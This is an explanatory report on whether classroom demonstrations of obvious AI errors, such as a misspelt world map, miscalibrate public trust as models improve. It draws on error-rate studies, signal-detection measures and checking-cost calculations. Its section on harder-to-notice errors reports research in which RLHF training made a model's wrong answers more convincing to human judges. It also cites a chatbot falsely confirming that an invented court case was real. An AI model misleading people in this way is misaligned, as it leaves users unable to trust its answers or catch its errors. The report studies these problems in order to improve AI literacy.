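# Do demonstrations of obvious AI errors miscalibrate public trust as models improve?

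## What would it mean for an error demonstration to miscalibrate trust?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to use artificial intelligence sensibly, including knowing when not to use it. AI literacy lessons often include an error demonstration, in which a teacher shows learners a plainly wrong AI output to lower or correct their trust. At a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, for example, an instructor asked an AI tool for a world map and got one with Mali spelled "Mail" (Gecker and Bynum, *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, 2026).

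A demonstration miscalibrates trust if it leaves people trusting an AI system more or less than its performance justifies. This can happen straight away, or later, because AI systems improve from one release to the next and a learner may keep an outdated picture of them for years. No known study has followed the same learners from a demonstration through several generations of models, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

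A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong on a given kind of task, and the figure means little without the task. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork. One model got 93% of its answers right overall, but only 32% when reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions.

Hallucination is a narrower term than error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, which it treats as a special case of the errors that language models make. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. "Mail" for Mali is an error, but it is hardly a hallucination in either sense, because nobody would believe it. Kalai and colleagues give a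 different kind of example. They asked a chatbot for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, and each looked just like a correct answer. The "Mail" example does not show a class this kind of error.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on cockpits, ships and factories, gives the standard definition of trust in machines: the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For a chatbot, trust amounts to a person's view of how dependable it is, which researchers usually measure by asking. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects an output.

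Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but doesn't determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Someone can also doubt a chatbot's answer but use it anyway because a deadline is ten minutes away. Some experiments therefore measure both trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers look at an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and choose each time between using the verdict and doing more research, and asked about trust separately. A lesson could easily change what learners say about AI without changing what they do, and a study that used only a questionnaire would miss this.

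Whether a particular act of reliance was a mistake depends on the output:

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Both kinds of mistake have a long history. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. An error demonstration is meant to reduce overreliance (the bottom left cell of the table). The worry is that it could increase underreliance (the top right cell) and, less obviously, overreliance as well.

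Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right on the task at hand, so calibrated trust in a bad system is low. Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust, which is how closely it attaches to a particular function of a system or a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. Specificity matters for demonstrations because a teacher shows a failure at one task, and the learner may draw a conclusion about all tasks.

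A single example of an AI error does not affect everyone's trust in the same way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with a questionnaire that included an example of a hallucination. One respondent, apparently new to the idea, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". About a quarter said that how much they checked depended on the consequences of a mistake. One said they relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important questions outside their own knowledge. These habits are self-reported, and Ryser and colleagues note that some respondents contradicted themselves.

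### Three things a demonstration can teach

A learner may leave an error demonstration with a belief about the error rate ("these tools get a lot wrong"), a way to recognise errors ("look for garbled words") or a habit of checking ("look it up before you use it"). One silly map can teach all three, but they go out of date in different ways.

One output is weak evidence of a tool's error rate. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up had a perfect run on a single case, but only 32 met a fuller standard that included accuracy over repeated runs and several cases. A single failure is equally weak evidence, and weaker still if the teacher chose the task because the tool fails at it. Even a belief that is accurate at the time can lead to under-reliance later. This would happen if a learner correctly believed that the tool got 20% of such tasks wrong, but still expected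 that rate from a later model that got 2% wrong.

Experience might correct miscalibrated trust, though probably slowly. In the experiments behind *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people adjusted too little after both successes and failures, so their beliefs were slow to approach the AI's true accuracy. Without feedback, their beliefs may not approach it at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who never learned whether the advice was correct did not adjust significantly to how good the different models were. By the last of those trials, the models were changing the minds of initially unsure participants 89% of the time. People with outdated beliefs can therefore also trust AI too much. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept their trust in a system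 after an update had made it worse.

Learning how far to trust a system is harder when its errors are rare, because users see fewer of them. Someone who carefully checks 20 answers from a system with a 20% error rate has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. At a 2% error rate, the same person has only a one-in-three chance. Professional auditors face a similar problem. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that as a model's errors become rare, the amount of checking needed to establish how well its confidence matches its accuracy grows without bound. An ordinary user cannot expect to notice the difference between a 2% and a 0.5% error rate by feel.

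The visible sign fails in the opposite direction, by encouraging too much trust. Suppose learners take from the map that AI errors look garbled. Once a new model spells everything correctly, looking for garbled text won't help them catch its errors. Worse, they may assume that clean text is correct, and the demonstration would have helped to cause that over-reliance.

There is some theoretical reason to expect crude errors to disappear before plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, which has a pattern that a language model can learn, with arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, which have none. They derive a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies only to that stage and that type of fact, so it does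 not give the error rate of a finished product that can search the web. Still, the result suggests that correct spelling is poor evidence that the content is true. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, expect the problem to grow because the outputs of more capable systems look more convincing when they are wrong. They argue for this without measuring it, but it is hard to see what would make it false in general.

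A habit of checking holds up better as models improve, because it doesn't depend on any claim about the model that an upgrade could make false. It can fail only if checking comes to take too much effort or people let the habit lapse. Checking already takes effort. The long-term users interviewed for *"If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is"* (2026) described assuming that an output is wrong until they have checked it. One opened several chatbots at once and compared their answers. Twenty-two participants had stopped using the tool for particular tasks while keeping it for others, which spares them the checking but also loses them whatever the tool did well. When models improve, each check takes as long as before but finds fewer errors.

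The same demonstration could therefore make a learner too suspicious because of the belief it teaches and too easily satisfied because of the sign it teaches. Asking whether it "lowers trust" would not distinguish these two effects.

### Suspicion and discernment

People also need discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, because matching their overall level of trust to the overall error rate is not enough. A person who knows that a system is right 90% of the time and rejects one answer in ten at random will still accept nine out of ten errors.

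Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this ability from a general readiness to say "wrong". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Treat a wrong output as the signal. The hit rate H is then the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Two measures follow:

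- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias, or criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and higher values mean that the person distinguishes them better. A positive c means that the person generally leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c towards rejecting them, whatever their quality.

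Some invented figures show what the measures are for. Each row describes a learner at a different point:

| Learner | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| After a lesson that only raises suspicion | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 |
| After a lesson that improves discrimination | 74% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.32 |

A class test containing only wrong outputs would give both taught learners the same mark, 74%. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that professional tests of AI skill reward suspicion if they score only the errors caught, so a fair test must also include true but surprising statements for the candidate to leave alone. Small tests also need a correction, because a learner who catches all of four planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half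 a hit and divides by one more than the number of errors, which gives 90%.

The rarer errors are, the more good answers mere suspicion throws out for each extra error it catches. Suppose the learners in the first two rows each see 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The suspicious learner catches 48 more errors than the other and throws out 128 more good answers, or fewer than three per extra error caught. If the model improves until only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same suspicion catches about five more errors and throws out 157 more good answers, or more than 30 per extra error. The same learner's suspicion therefore goes from a tolerable tradeoff to a poor one as the model improves.

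Under Peh and colleagues' formula for the best criterion, a person should reject an output when the evidence that it is wrong outweighs the evidence that it is right by at least a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds that an output is right, multiplied by the harm of rejecting a right output relative to that of accepting a wrong one. If the two harms are equal, the ratio is 4 at a 20% error rate and 49 at a 2% rate. If accepting a wrong output is 30 times as harmful, the ratios fall to about 0.13 and 1.6. Even then, users should be more accepting of the better model's outputs. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

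People already err towards strictness in at least one common situation, when an AI's advice contradicts an answer they have already formed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied this situation by pooling more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. People rejected the advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly −0.6, which means that people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were markedly inclined to reject both. (Berger and colleagues count right advice as the signal, so their c has the opposite sign.) For the hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped people a good deal, and a lesson in suspicion would have harmed them.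 The finding comes mostly from yes-or-no tasks and doesn't cover people who have no prior answer, such as somebody asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

### When checking pays

Besides accepting or rejecting an AI's answer on sight, users can take time to check it. The Charleston student course teaches pupils to "always verify" factual information from generative AI, according to the Associated Press in *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, but that cannot be the right rule for every occasion.

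Let p be the error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error (a plain probability, unrelated to d′), L the loss from an uncaught error and k the cost of one check. Someone who does not check loses p × L on average. Someone who checks pays k every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L through the errors that slip past. Checking is the cheaper course when

p × d × L > k

or, put as a threshold, when the error rate exceeds k ÷ (d × L). Factories have used the idea for decades. W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, argued in 1986 that a firm should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of accepting a defective part, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts. That is the same rule with a perfect check, d = 1. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026)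 derives a rule of the same form for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another.

Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs 60 minutes to put right. The threshold is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. Above that error rate checking pays, and below it checking wastes time. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 30% of errors |
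|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4.2% | 11% |
| 600 minutes | 0.4% | 1.1% |

In the right-hand column, errors are subtle and a quick check catches only 30% of them. Checking is therefore worth less, and the threshold for it rises to 11%, but the output is no safer. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while its remaining errors become harder to spot, so that d drops from 0.8 to 0.3. If a missed error wastes an hour, a user of the old model does best to check each output, and loses an average of 3.2 minutes per output to checking and missed errors. With the new model, the user does best to skip the check and loses an average of 3.0 minutes, so halving the error rate saves twelve seconds per output. The sensible response in such a case may be to use a different kind of check, or not to use the tool for that task.

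The calculation also ignores the chance that a check leads someone to "correct" a right answer, and it treats p as known. Most users have only a belief about p, perhaps from a demonstration. Someone who believes the error rate is 20% when it is 2% will keep spending 2 minutes on checks worth less than one minute. Users also don't have to treat all outputs alike. In Ahuja's trials, when a tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share to review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups.

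Less checking can therefore be the right response to a better model. A drop in checking is not in itself a sign of complacency, which means checking less than the system's reliability and the stakes warrant. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, the check saves more time than it takes, whether a mistake wastes one hour or ten. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the check saves on average about half a minute when a mistake would waste one hour, and nearly five minutes when it would waste ten. A learner using the more reliable model is right to skip the check in the one-hour case and keep it in the ten-hour case.

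## Which errors do AI literacy courses show, and do current models still make them?

The Charleston map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and gave dozens of other countries misspelt or meaningless names. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, runs AI for Education, which trains teachers and helps school districts write AI policies. She typed the request into an AI tool in front of an auditorium of educators, who gasped and laughed, and she recommended "the map demo" to anyone who wanted pupils not to over-trust such tools. Fortune carried the Associated Press report under a stronger headline, *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026). Bickerstaff had not gone that far, but a class could easily move from "don't over-trust" to "stop trusting".

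The district's course for students covers a different kind of error. It uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that the answer may include made-up studies presented with complete confidence, and it teaches students to always verify. Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher, told Gecker and Bynum that teachers were still working out how to avoid scaring students off AI without pushing them towards it.

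AI for Education also publishes a 90-minute lesson called "Hallucination Detective", part of its *Introduction to AI for Students*. Pupils study a real case, then question a chatbot and fact-check its answers. The organisation therefore uses an absurd error to get pupils' attention and plausible errors to teach checking, so a school that borrows only the absurd error leaves out the practice in checking.

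### What the courses teach

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on June 18, 2026. More than 2,000 people had commented on a draft, according to Rowe (2026) in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The *Interactive AILit Framework* lists 19 competences, one of which is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output. At the basic level, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the next level, they plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check whether any of the restaurants an AI tool recommends are out of date or invented. Advanced pupils check AI accounts of a historical event against primary and secondary sources, and argue for the account they would use.

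None of these exercises depends on the AI failing. If every restaurant turns out to exist, the pupils have still practised checking and learned something true about the tool. But if a teacher types the prompt for the map demonstration and gets a perfect map, the class sees the opposite of what the teacher planned to show.

According to the framework's background material, generative AI can make fact and fabrication hard to distinguish. The "Sopth" example doesn't teach this. The material also lists critical thinking, context and originality among the things AI lacks. That list seems more likely to become outdated than anything else in the framework, because it describes what AI systems can do rather than what learners should do.

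The full text of the OECD and European Union (2026) framework describes an activity that comes closer to measuring reliability. Advanced learners design criteria for judging an AI system, then compare its performance across inputs and users. This takes far longer than a map exercise, but with enough cases it would give learners an error rate for a stated task, and they could repeat it when the model changed.

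UNESCO published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. The student framework groups 12 competencies under four headings: human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. Neither framework is built around particular AI failures, so a new model is unlikely to make them obsolete, but they also give teachers fewer examples to show in class.

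Thirty-seven US states have published AI guidance, by Gecker and Bynum's count, and it is mostly about how schools should use AI. The Illinois State Board of Education built its guidance around the relationship between teacher and student, as a 2025 state law required. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction describes its role as helping educators use generative AI safely to improve learning. In Utah, the state's AI education specialist trained over 7,000 teachers in a year, starting with how AI works and also covering bias and hallucinations. Kristina Yamada of the state board suggested telling younger children that "A program can lie," a general claim about AI that doesn't specify on which tasks or how often.

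Lesson plans get closer to actual errors. *Truth, Tricks, and AI* is a one-hour lesson for grades 6 to 12 on viral claims, hallucinations, deepfakes and visual glitches. Day of AI, a curriculum project, made the lesson and describes its method as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources report about it. The American Federation of Teachers, a large US union, hosts the lesson on Share My Lesson, its site for sharing classroom materials. The page recorded 36 downloads, and the lesson's publication there doesn't show that it has been taught.

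The subtlest error in any of this material appears in Microsoft's *Use the AI Literacy Framework to clarify decisions*. A coach receives an AI summary of notes from a classroom observation and finds that it leaves out three key teaching moments. Nothing in the summary is false or garbled, so the coach can find the omission only by comparing the summary with the notes or remembering the lesson.

Courses teach visible signs of AI generation mostly in lessons about pictures and video. The University of California's *Detecting AI Generated Misinformation* (2025) opens with pictures of Obama and the Pope and a discussion of hands, ears and lighting, followed by ten minutes on visual and cultural inconsistencies. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, pairs common signs of AI-generated media with tools such as reverse image search. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, recommends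 in its *2025 year in review* (2025) looking for distorted background text in videos, but puts more weight on checking who is sharing the video and finding a second source.

Sorted by what they teach, the materials look like this:

| Material | How often AI is wrong | Visible sign | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charleston map | Implied: often | Garbled names | None in the map itself |
| Charleston student course | It "might" be wildly inaccurate | None reported | Verify every fact |
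| OECD and European Commission | No figure | Little emphasis | Consult trusted sources, then accept, revise or reject |
| Day of AI | It can be wrong | Visual glitches | Lateral reading |
| University of California | No figure | Hands, ears, lighting | Source, date and location of a video |
| News Literacy Project | "Frequently" | Distorted background text | Second source |
| Microsoft | No figure | None | Look for what is missing |

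The written courses mostly teach pupils to check what AI tells them. Their claims about how often AI is wrong are vague, and a pupil told that chatbots are "frequently inaccurate" cannot tell whether that means 5% or 50%, or on which questions. So the written courses are less likely to become outdated as models improve than the map would suggest. But a class will probably remember laughing at the map better than a line about trusted sources.

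Few of the materials warn learners that their advice may become outdated. An expert interviewed by Education Week (2025) did, and expected AI to get better at some things and worse at others. The expert urged teachers to keep asking, "What are they today, how are they changing?"

Some advice may never have worked well. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information, spent two weeks in 2025 trying free AI tools on more than 1,000 items. Popular prompting advice at the time included removing irrelevant detail before asking. Caulfield (2026) reports in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)* that this made fact-checking worse, and that the best start was to paste in the whole messy item without asking anything.

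### Five classic failures

Few studies have systematically tested 2026 models on the classic demonstrations, so the latest good evidence for some demonstrations is a year or more old.

Of the errors that AI literacy courses show, malformed hands are the most outdated. Six-fingered hands were a running joke about image generators in 2022 and early 2023. The generators had learned from photographs in which hands are small, partly hidden and in many different positions, and their training didn't require them to count fingers. Midjourney, a popular generator, noticeably improved hands with its fifth version in March 2023, and other companies followed. Bad hands still turn up, especially in crowded scenes or from older generators, but a lesson that featured them in July 2025 was already two years out of date. The Associated Press' *It's International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification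 skills* (April 2026) described AI content as increasingly hard to separate from fact.

Letter-counting errors became widely known in the summer of 2024, when people found that leading chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry". A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long. A model that receives "strawberry" as something like "str", "aw" and "berry" can count the r's only if it has learned how each chunk is spelled. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can spell the word one letter at a time and count. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and it answered the question correctly.

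Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users found that it still miscounted letters, giving "blueberry" three b's instead of two. The product sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model, and a question that looks trivial was likely to go to the fast one. A correct answer on "strawberry" is weak evidence of progress, because the example is now common in the web text that models learn from. A teacher can better test whether a free chatbot still has this weakness by trying several long, unusual words.

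The labelled map is the most recent of the five failures, from a session on July 22, 2026 that Gecker and Bynum covered. They do not name the tool, so the map is not evidence of how the best image generators perform. Lehigh University's *AI Literacy in Education* used a similar example, an AI-drawn map of the Underground Railroad, the network of routes by which enslaved people escaped to freedom. For years, image generators imitated lettering as if it were a texture, producing shapes that looked like words from a distance. Newer ones do much better. OpenAI's 2025 image generator could produce readable paragraphs, and in November 2025 Google promoted one largely on its ability to make labelled diagrams.

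A world map is still hard for image generators because it needs nearly 200 small labels, each spelt correctly and in the right place. It is also a poor test of what a chatbot knows, since a chatbot whose image generator writes "Sopth" across Egypt can still spell "Egypt" in a sentence. If the chatbot can run code, it can also plot the map from a geographical data file, which supplies the correct names. The demonstration therefore shows a weakness in one way of making pictures, which pupils could reasonably mistake for a gap in AI's knowledge of geography.

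Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, drew ridicule within days of their US launch in May 2024. One suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and another recommended eating a small rock every day. The glue came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit and the rock from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The system had summarised these sources fairly accurately, so the failure was in source selection. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and user-written posts. In April 2025 people found a new kind of error by typing in invented proverbs such as "You can't lick a badger twice", which AI Overviews confidently explained.

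In a more serious recent case, the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that an AI Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what these patients need. Low-fat eating sounds like ordinary medical advice, so a reader without training would have no reason to doubt it. Teachers still use the feature in class, and Ofgang (2026) describes it in *Fact-Checking Google's AI Overviews With Students* as a good place to study "the best and worst of what AI can offer". Studying it this way seems more useful than collecting old screenshots of the glue answer.

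Invented citations have lasted longest. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. A citation has a strict format but largely arbitrary contents, so a model can learn the format perfectly and still guess the contents. Kalai and colleagues analysed the same problem using strangers' birthdays. Web search helps if the tool does search and copies the details correctly.

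One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The University of Calgary's student handout *Evaluating AI Outputs* presents asking "Are you sure?" as the simplest test of an answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried such challenges on ten language models. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Newer models may change their answers less often, but asking a model to check itself is still a weak test because it involves no independent source. The lawyer could have looked up the case in a legal database in a few minutes.

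Invented citations became less common between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were invented, against 18% from GPT-4. Progress then slowed, or at least became uneven. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental health and found that 35 of 176 citations, or 20%, were invented. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, and nearly 30% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller one. These models would be expected to do worse than a 2026 tool with search, so the figures are best read as an upper limit for a careful user of a current product. They also show why a demonstration on one topic is a poor guide to the error rate on another.

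### How often current tools are wrong

There is no single error rate for chatbots, partly because testers count different things as errors. The main public tests of 2025 and early 2026 give figures from 9% to over 60%:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times and Oumi, February 2026: AI Overviews on short factual questions | Wrong answer | 9% |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2025: academic references from GPT-4o | The cited work does not exist | 20% |
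| OpenAI, 2025: GPT-5-thinking-mini on short factual questions, without search | Wrong answer, with refusals counted separately | 26% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025: ten chatbots asked about false news claims | Repeating the false claim | 35% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025: four assistants on news questions | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Tow Center, March 2025: eight AI search tools identifying news articles | Wrong or partly wrong article details | Over 60% |

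*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, but that figure includes missing or misleading sources, opinion presented as fact, and too little context. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. The study is sound, but a pupil who is told that "AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time" is misinformed about accuracy.

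For the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested AI search tools on a narrow task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The result was embarrassing because an ordinary search engine finds such articles easily, but it is little evidence of how the same tools would explain a topic such as photosynthesis.

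The questions in the New York Times and OpenAI tests came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. OpenAI compiled it in 2024 by looking for questions that its own model at the time tended to get wrong. Everyday questions are generally easier, so 9% probably overstates the error rate for ordinary searches with short factual answers. The figure does not apply to medical advice, where a summary can have the wrong emphasis without containing a false sentence.

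The trend also differs between these tests. Oumi, an AI company working with the newspaper, found that the share of wrong answers in AI Overviews fell from 15% in October 2025 to 9% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. But in a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. They declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025, often after searching the web, where the same false claims were widespread.

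OpenAI's figures, by contrast, show an improvement. Alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, the company published a comparison of two small models. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The newer model was slightly worse by the usual measure of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers it gave were right, compared with a quarter of the older model's. That makes it far better for somebody deciding whether to believe an answer. Students who remember only that chatbots "make things up" will not notice this change.

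### Whether the remaining errors are harder to notice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) came closest to testing this directly. It examined a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. After this training, the model was no better at difficult reading questions or programming tasks, but people who had a few minutes to judge each answer approved its wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The study compared two stages of training rather than a 2024 model with a 2026 one. Still, it shows that a developer can make errors more convincing without intending to.

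Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared successive models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Older models often avoided hard questions, which is the easiest kind of failure to notice, while newer ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, which human judges frequently accepted. The higher refusal rates in OpenAI's 2025 comparison suggest that developers can reverse this shift when they try.

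Links to sources should help too, but only if the sources support the answer. In the AI Overviews test, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, while overall accuracy improved. This made it harder for readers to confirm a right answer by following the links, and presumably harder to catch a wrong one. Experts also miss errors. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that a leading AI conference had accepted. Several experts had reviewed each paper.

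Crude AI errors have declined faster than convincing ones, but individual errors have not necessarily become subtler. Convincing errors already existed in 2023, when false court cases fooled practising lawyers and AI images still showed six-fingered hands. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, ten obviously and ten convincingly, and that its successor gets five wrong, one obviously and four convincingly. The convincing share of errors rises from half to four-fifths, but the number of convincing errors falls from ten to four. A user who checks nothing is therefore safer than before, but is also much less likely to see an obvious error that would prompt more care.

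People still notice some errors only after acting on them. The September 14, 2026 issue of *The Sift*, the News Literacy Project's newsletter, included a story about hikers who got lost after following a chatbot's advice (Minichiello, 2026). A wrong route may look fine to someone reading it on a phone at home.

### The tools that learners meet

Most people use a free version, the summary at the top of a search page or whatever their school has bought, rather than the best model available. Companies have an obvious reason to run cheaper, faster models where nobody pays by the question, so learners may keep seeing errors that the leading models have stopped making. The broadcasters tested free assistants for this reason, and Caulfield also worked with free tools. School purchasing adds a further delay. Utah's AI specialist widens access by negotiating privacy agreements and discounts for districts,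 but a product that a district approves one year may still be in its classrooms several model generations later.

In the Tow Center's test, the paid versions of two search tools answered more questions correctly than the free versions, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. The free versions' failures were easier to recognise.

A pupil can use three or four of these systems in a day without knowing which model is behind any of them. An absurd map from an image generator gives the pupil good reason to be wary of that generator. But the same pupil may later read a search summary about a medicine, where the error rate is different and a mistake would look like any other sentence.

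## What do people infer when they see an AI fail at something easy?

An adult who labeled Egypt "Sopth" on a map would probably be little help with geography or anything else that involves reading. People often draw this kind of conclusion about one another, and it usually works because someone who fails at easy things tends to fail at harder ones too. AI systems are less consistent. An image generator that cannot label a map may paint a convincing portrait, and a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "blueberry" may solve a university physics problem. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities the "jagged frontier".

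Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge AI as they would judge a person, assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. They called this human projection. If they are right, an absurd error can lower trust more than it should, because people take it as a sign of general incompetence.

### Why an easy failure looks so damning

The theory assumes that people use a simple model to judge ability. In this model, each agent, human or AI, has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the probability of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Test designers make the same assumptions when they score school exams.

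A further assumption makes some failures more telling than others. As tasks get easier, a strong agent's failure rate shrinks faster than a weak agent's:

strong agent's failure rate ÷ weak agent's failure rate is lower on easy tasks than on hard ones

(The February 2025 version of the paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its predictions need this direction, and the curves that exam boards commonly use have this property.)

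Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong tool succeeds at 98.8% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a weak tool at 90% and 10%. After seeing a single result, a person who reasons correctly from these figures should believe:

| Result | Chance that the tool is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 11% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% |
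| Success on an easy task | 52% |
| Success on a hard task | 83% |

If a person thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI tool is strong, seeing it fail one easy task cuts that estimate to 11%, because a strong tool almost never fails an easy task. The person will then expect the tool to do badly at hard tasks too.

Projection enters through the difficulty figures. In the model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for AI is a weighted average:

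perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

λ ranges from 0, where the person does not project at all, to 1, where the person judges entirely by human standards. Small lettering is easy for people but has been hard for image generators. Someone who knew that would treat a garbled map as a failure on a hard task and put the chance that the tool is strong at 36% instead of 11%.

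### Predictions about school maths

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and failed about as often on the questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

One study asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict that of a randomly chosen person, and paid them for accuracy. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right but only 65% of the hardest. They overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. Predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in human performance from question to question, but predictions about ChatGPT explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance.

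Next, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered one hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised the estimate. As the theory predicts, estimates fell further after ChatGPT failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. But failing a question that 9% of people get wrong lowered estimates by only about 5 percentage points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. This gap was about twice as large when participants were judging another person. Difficulty also mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded. A success on a very hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

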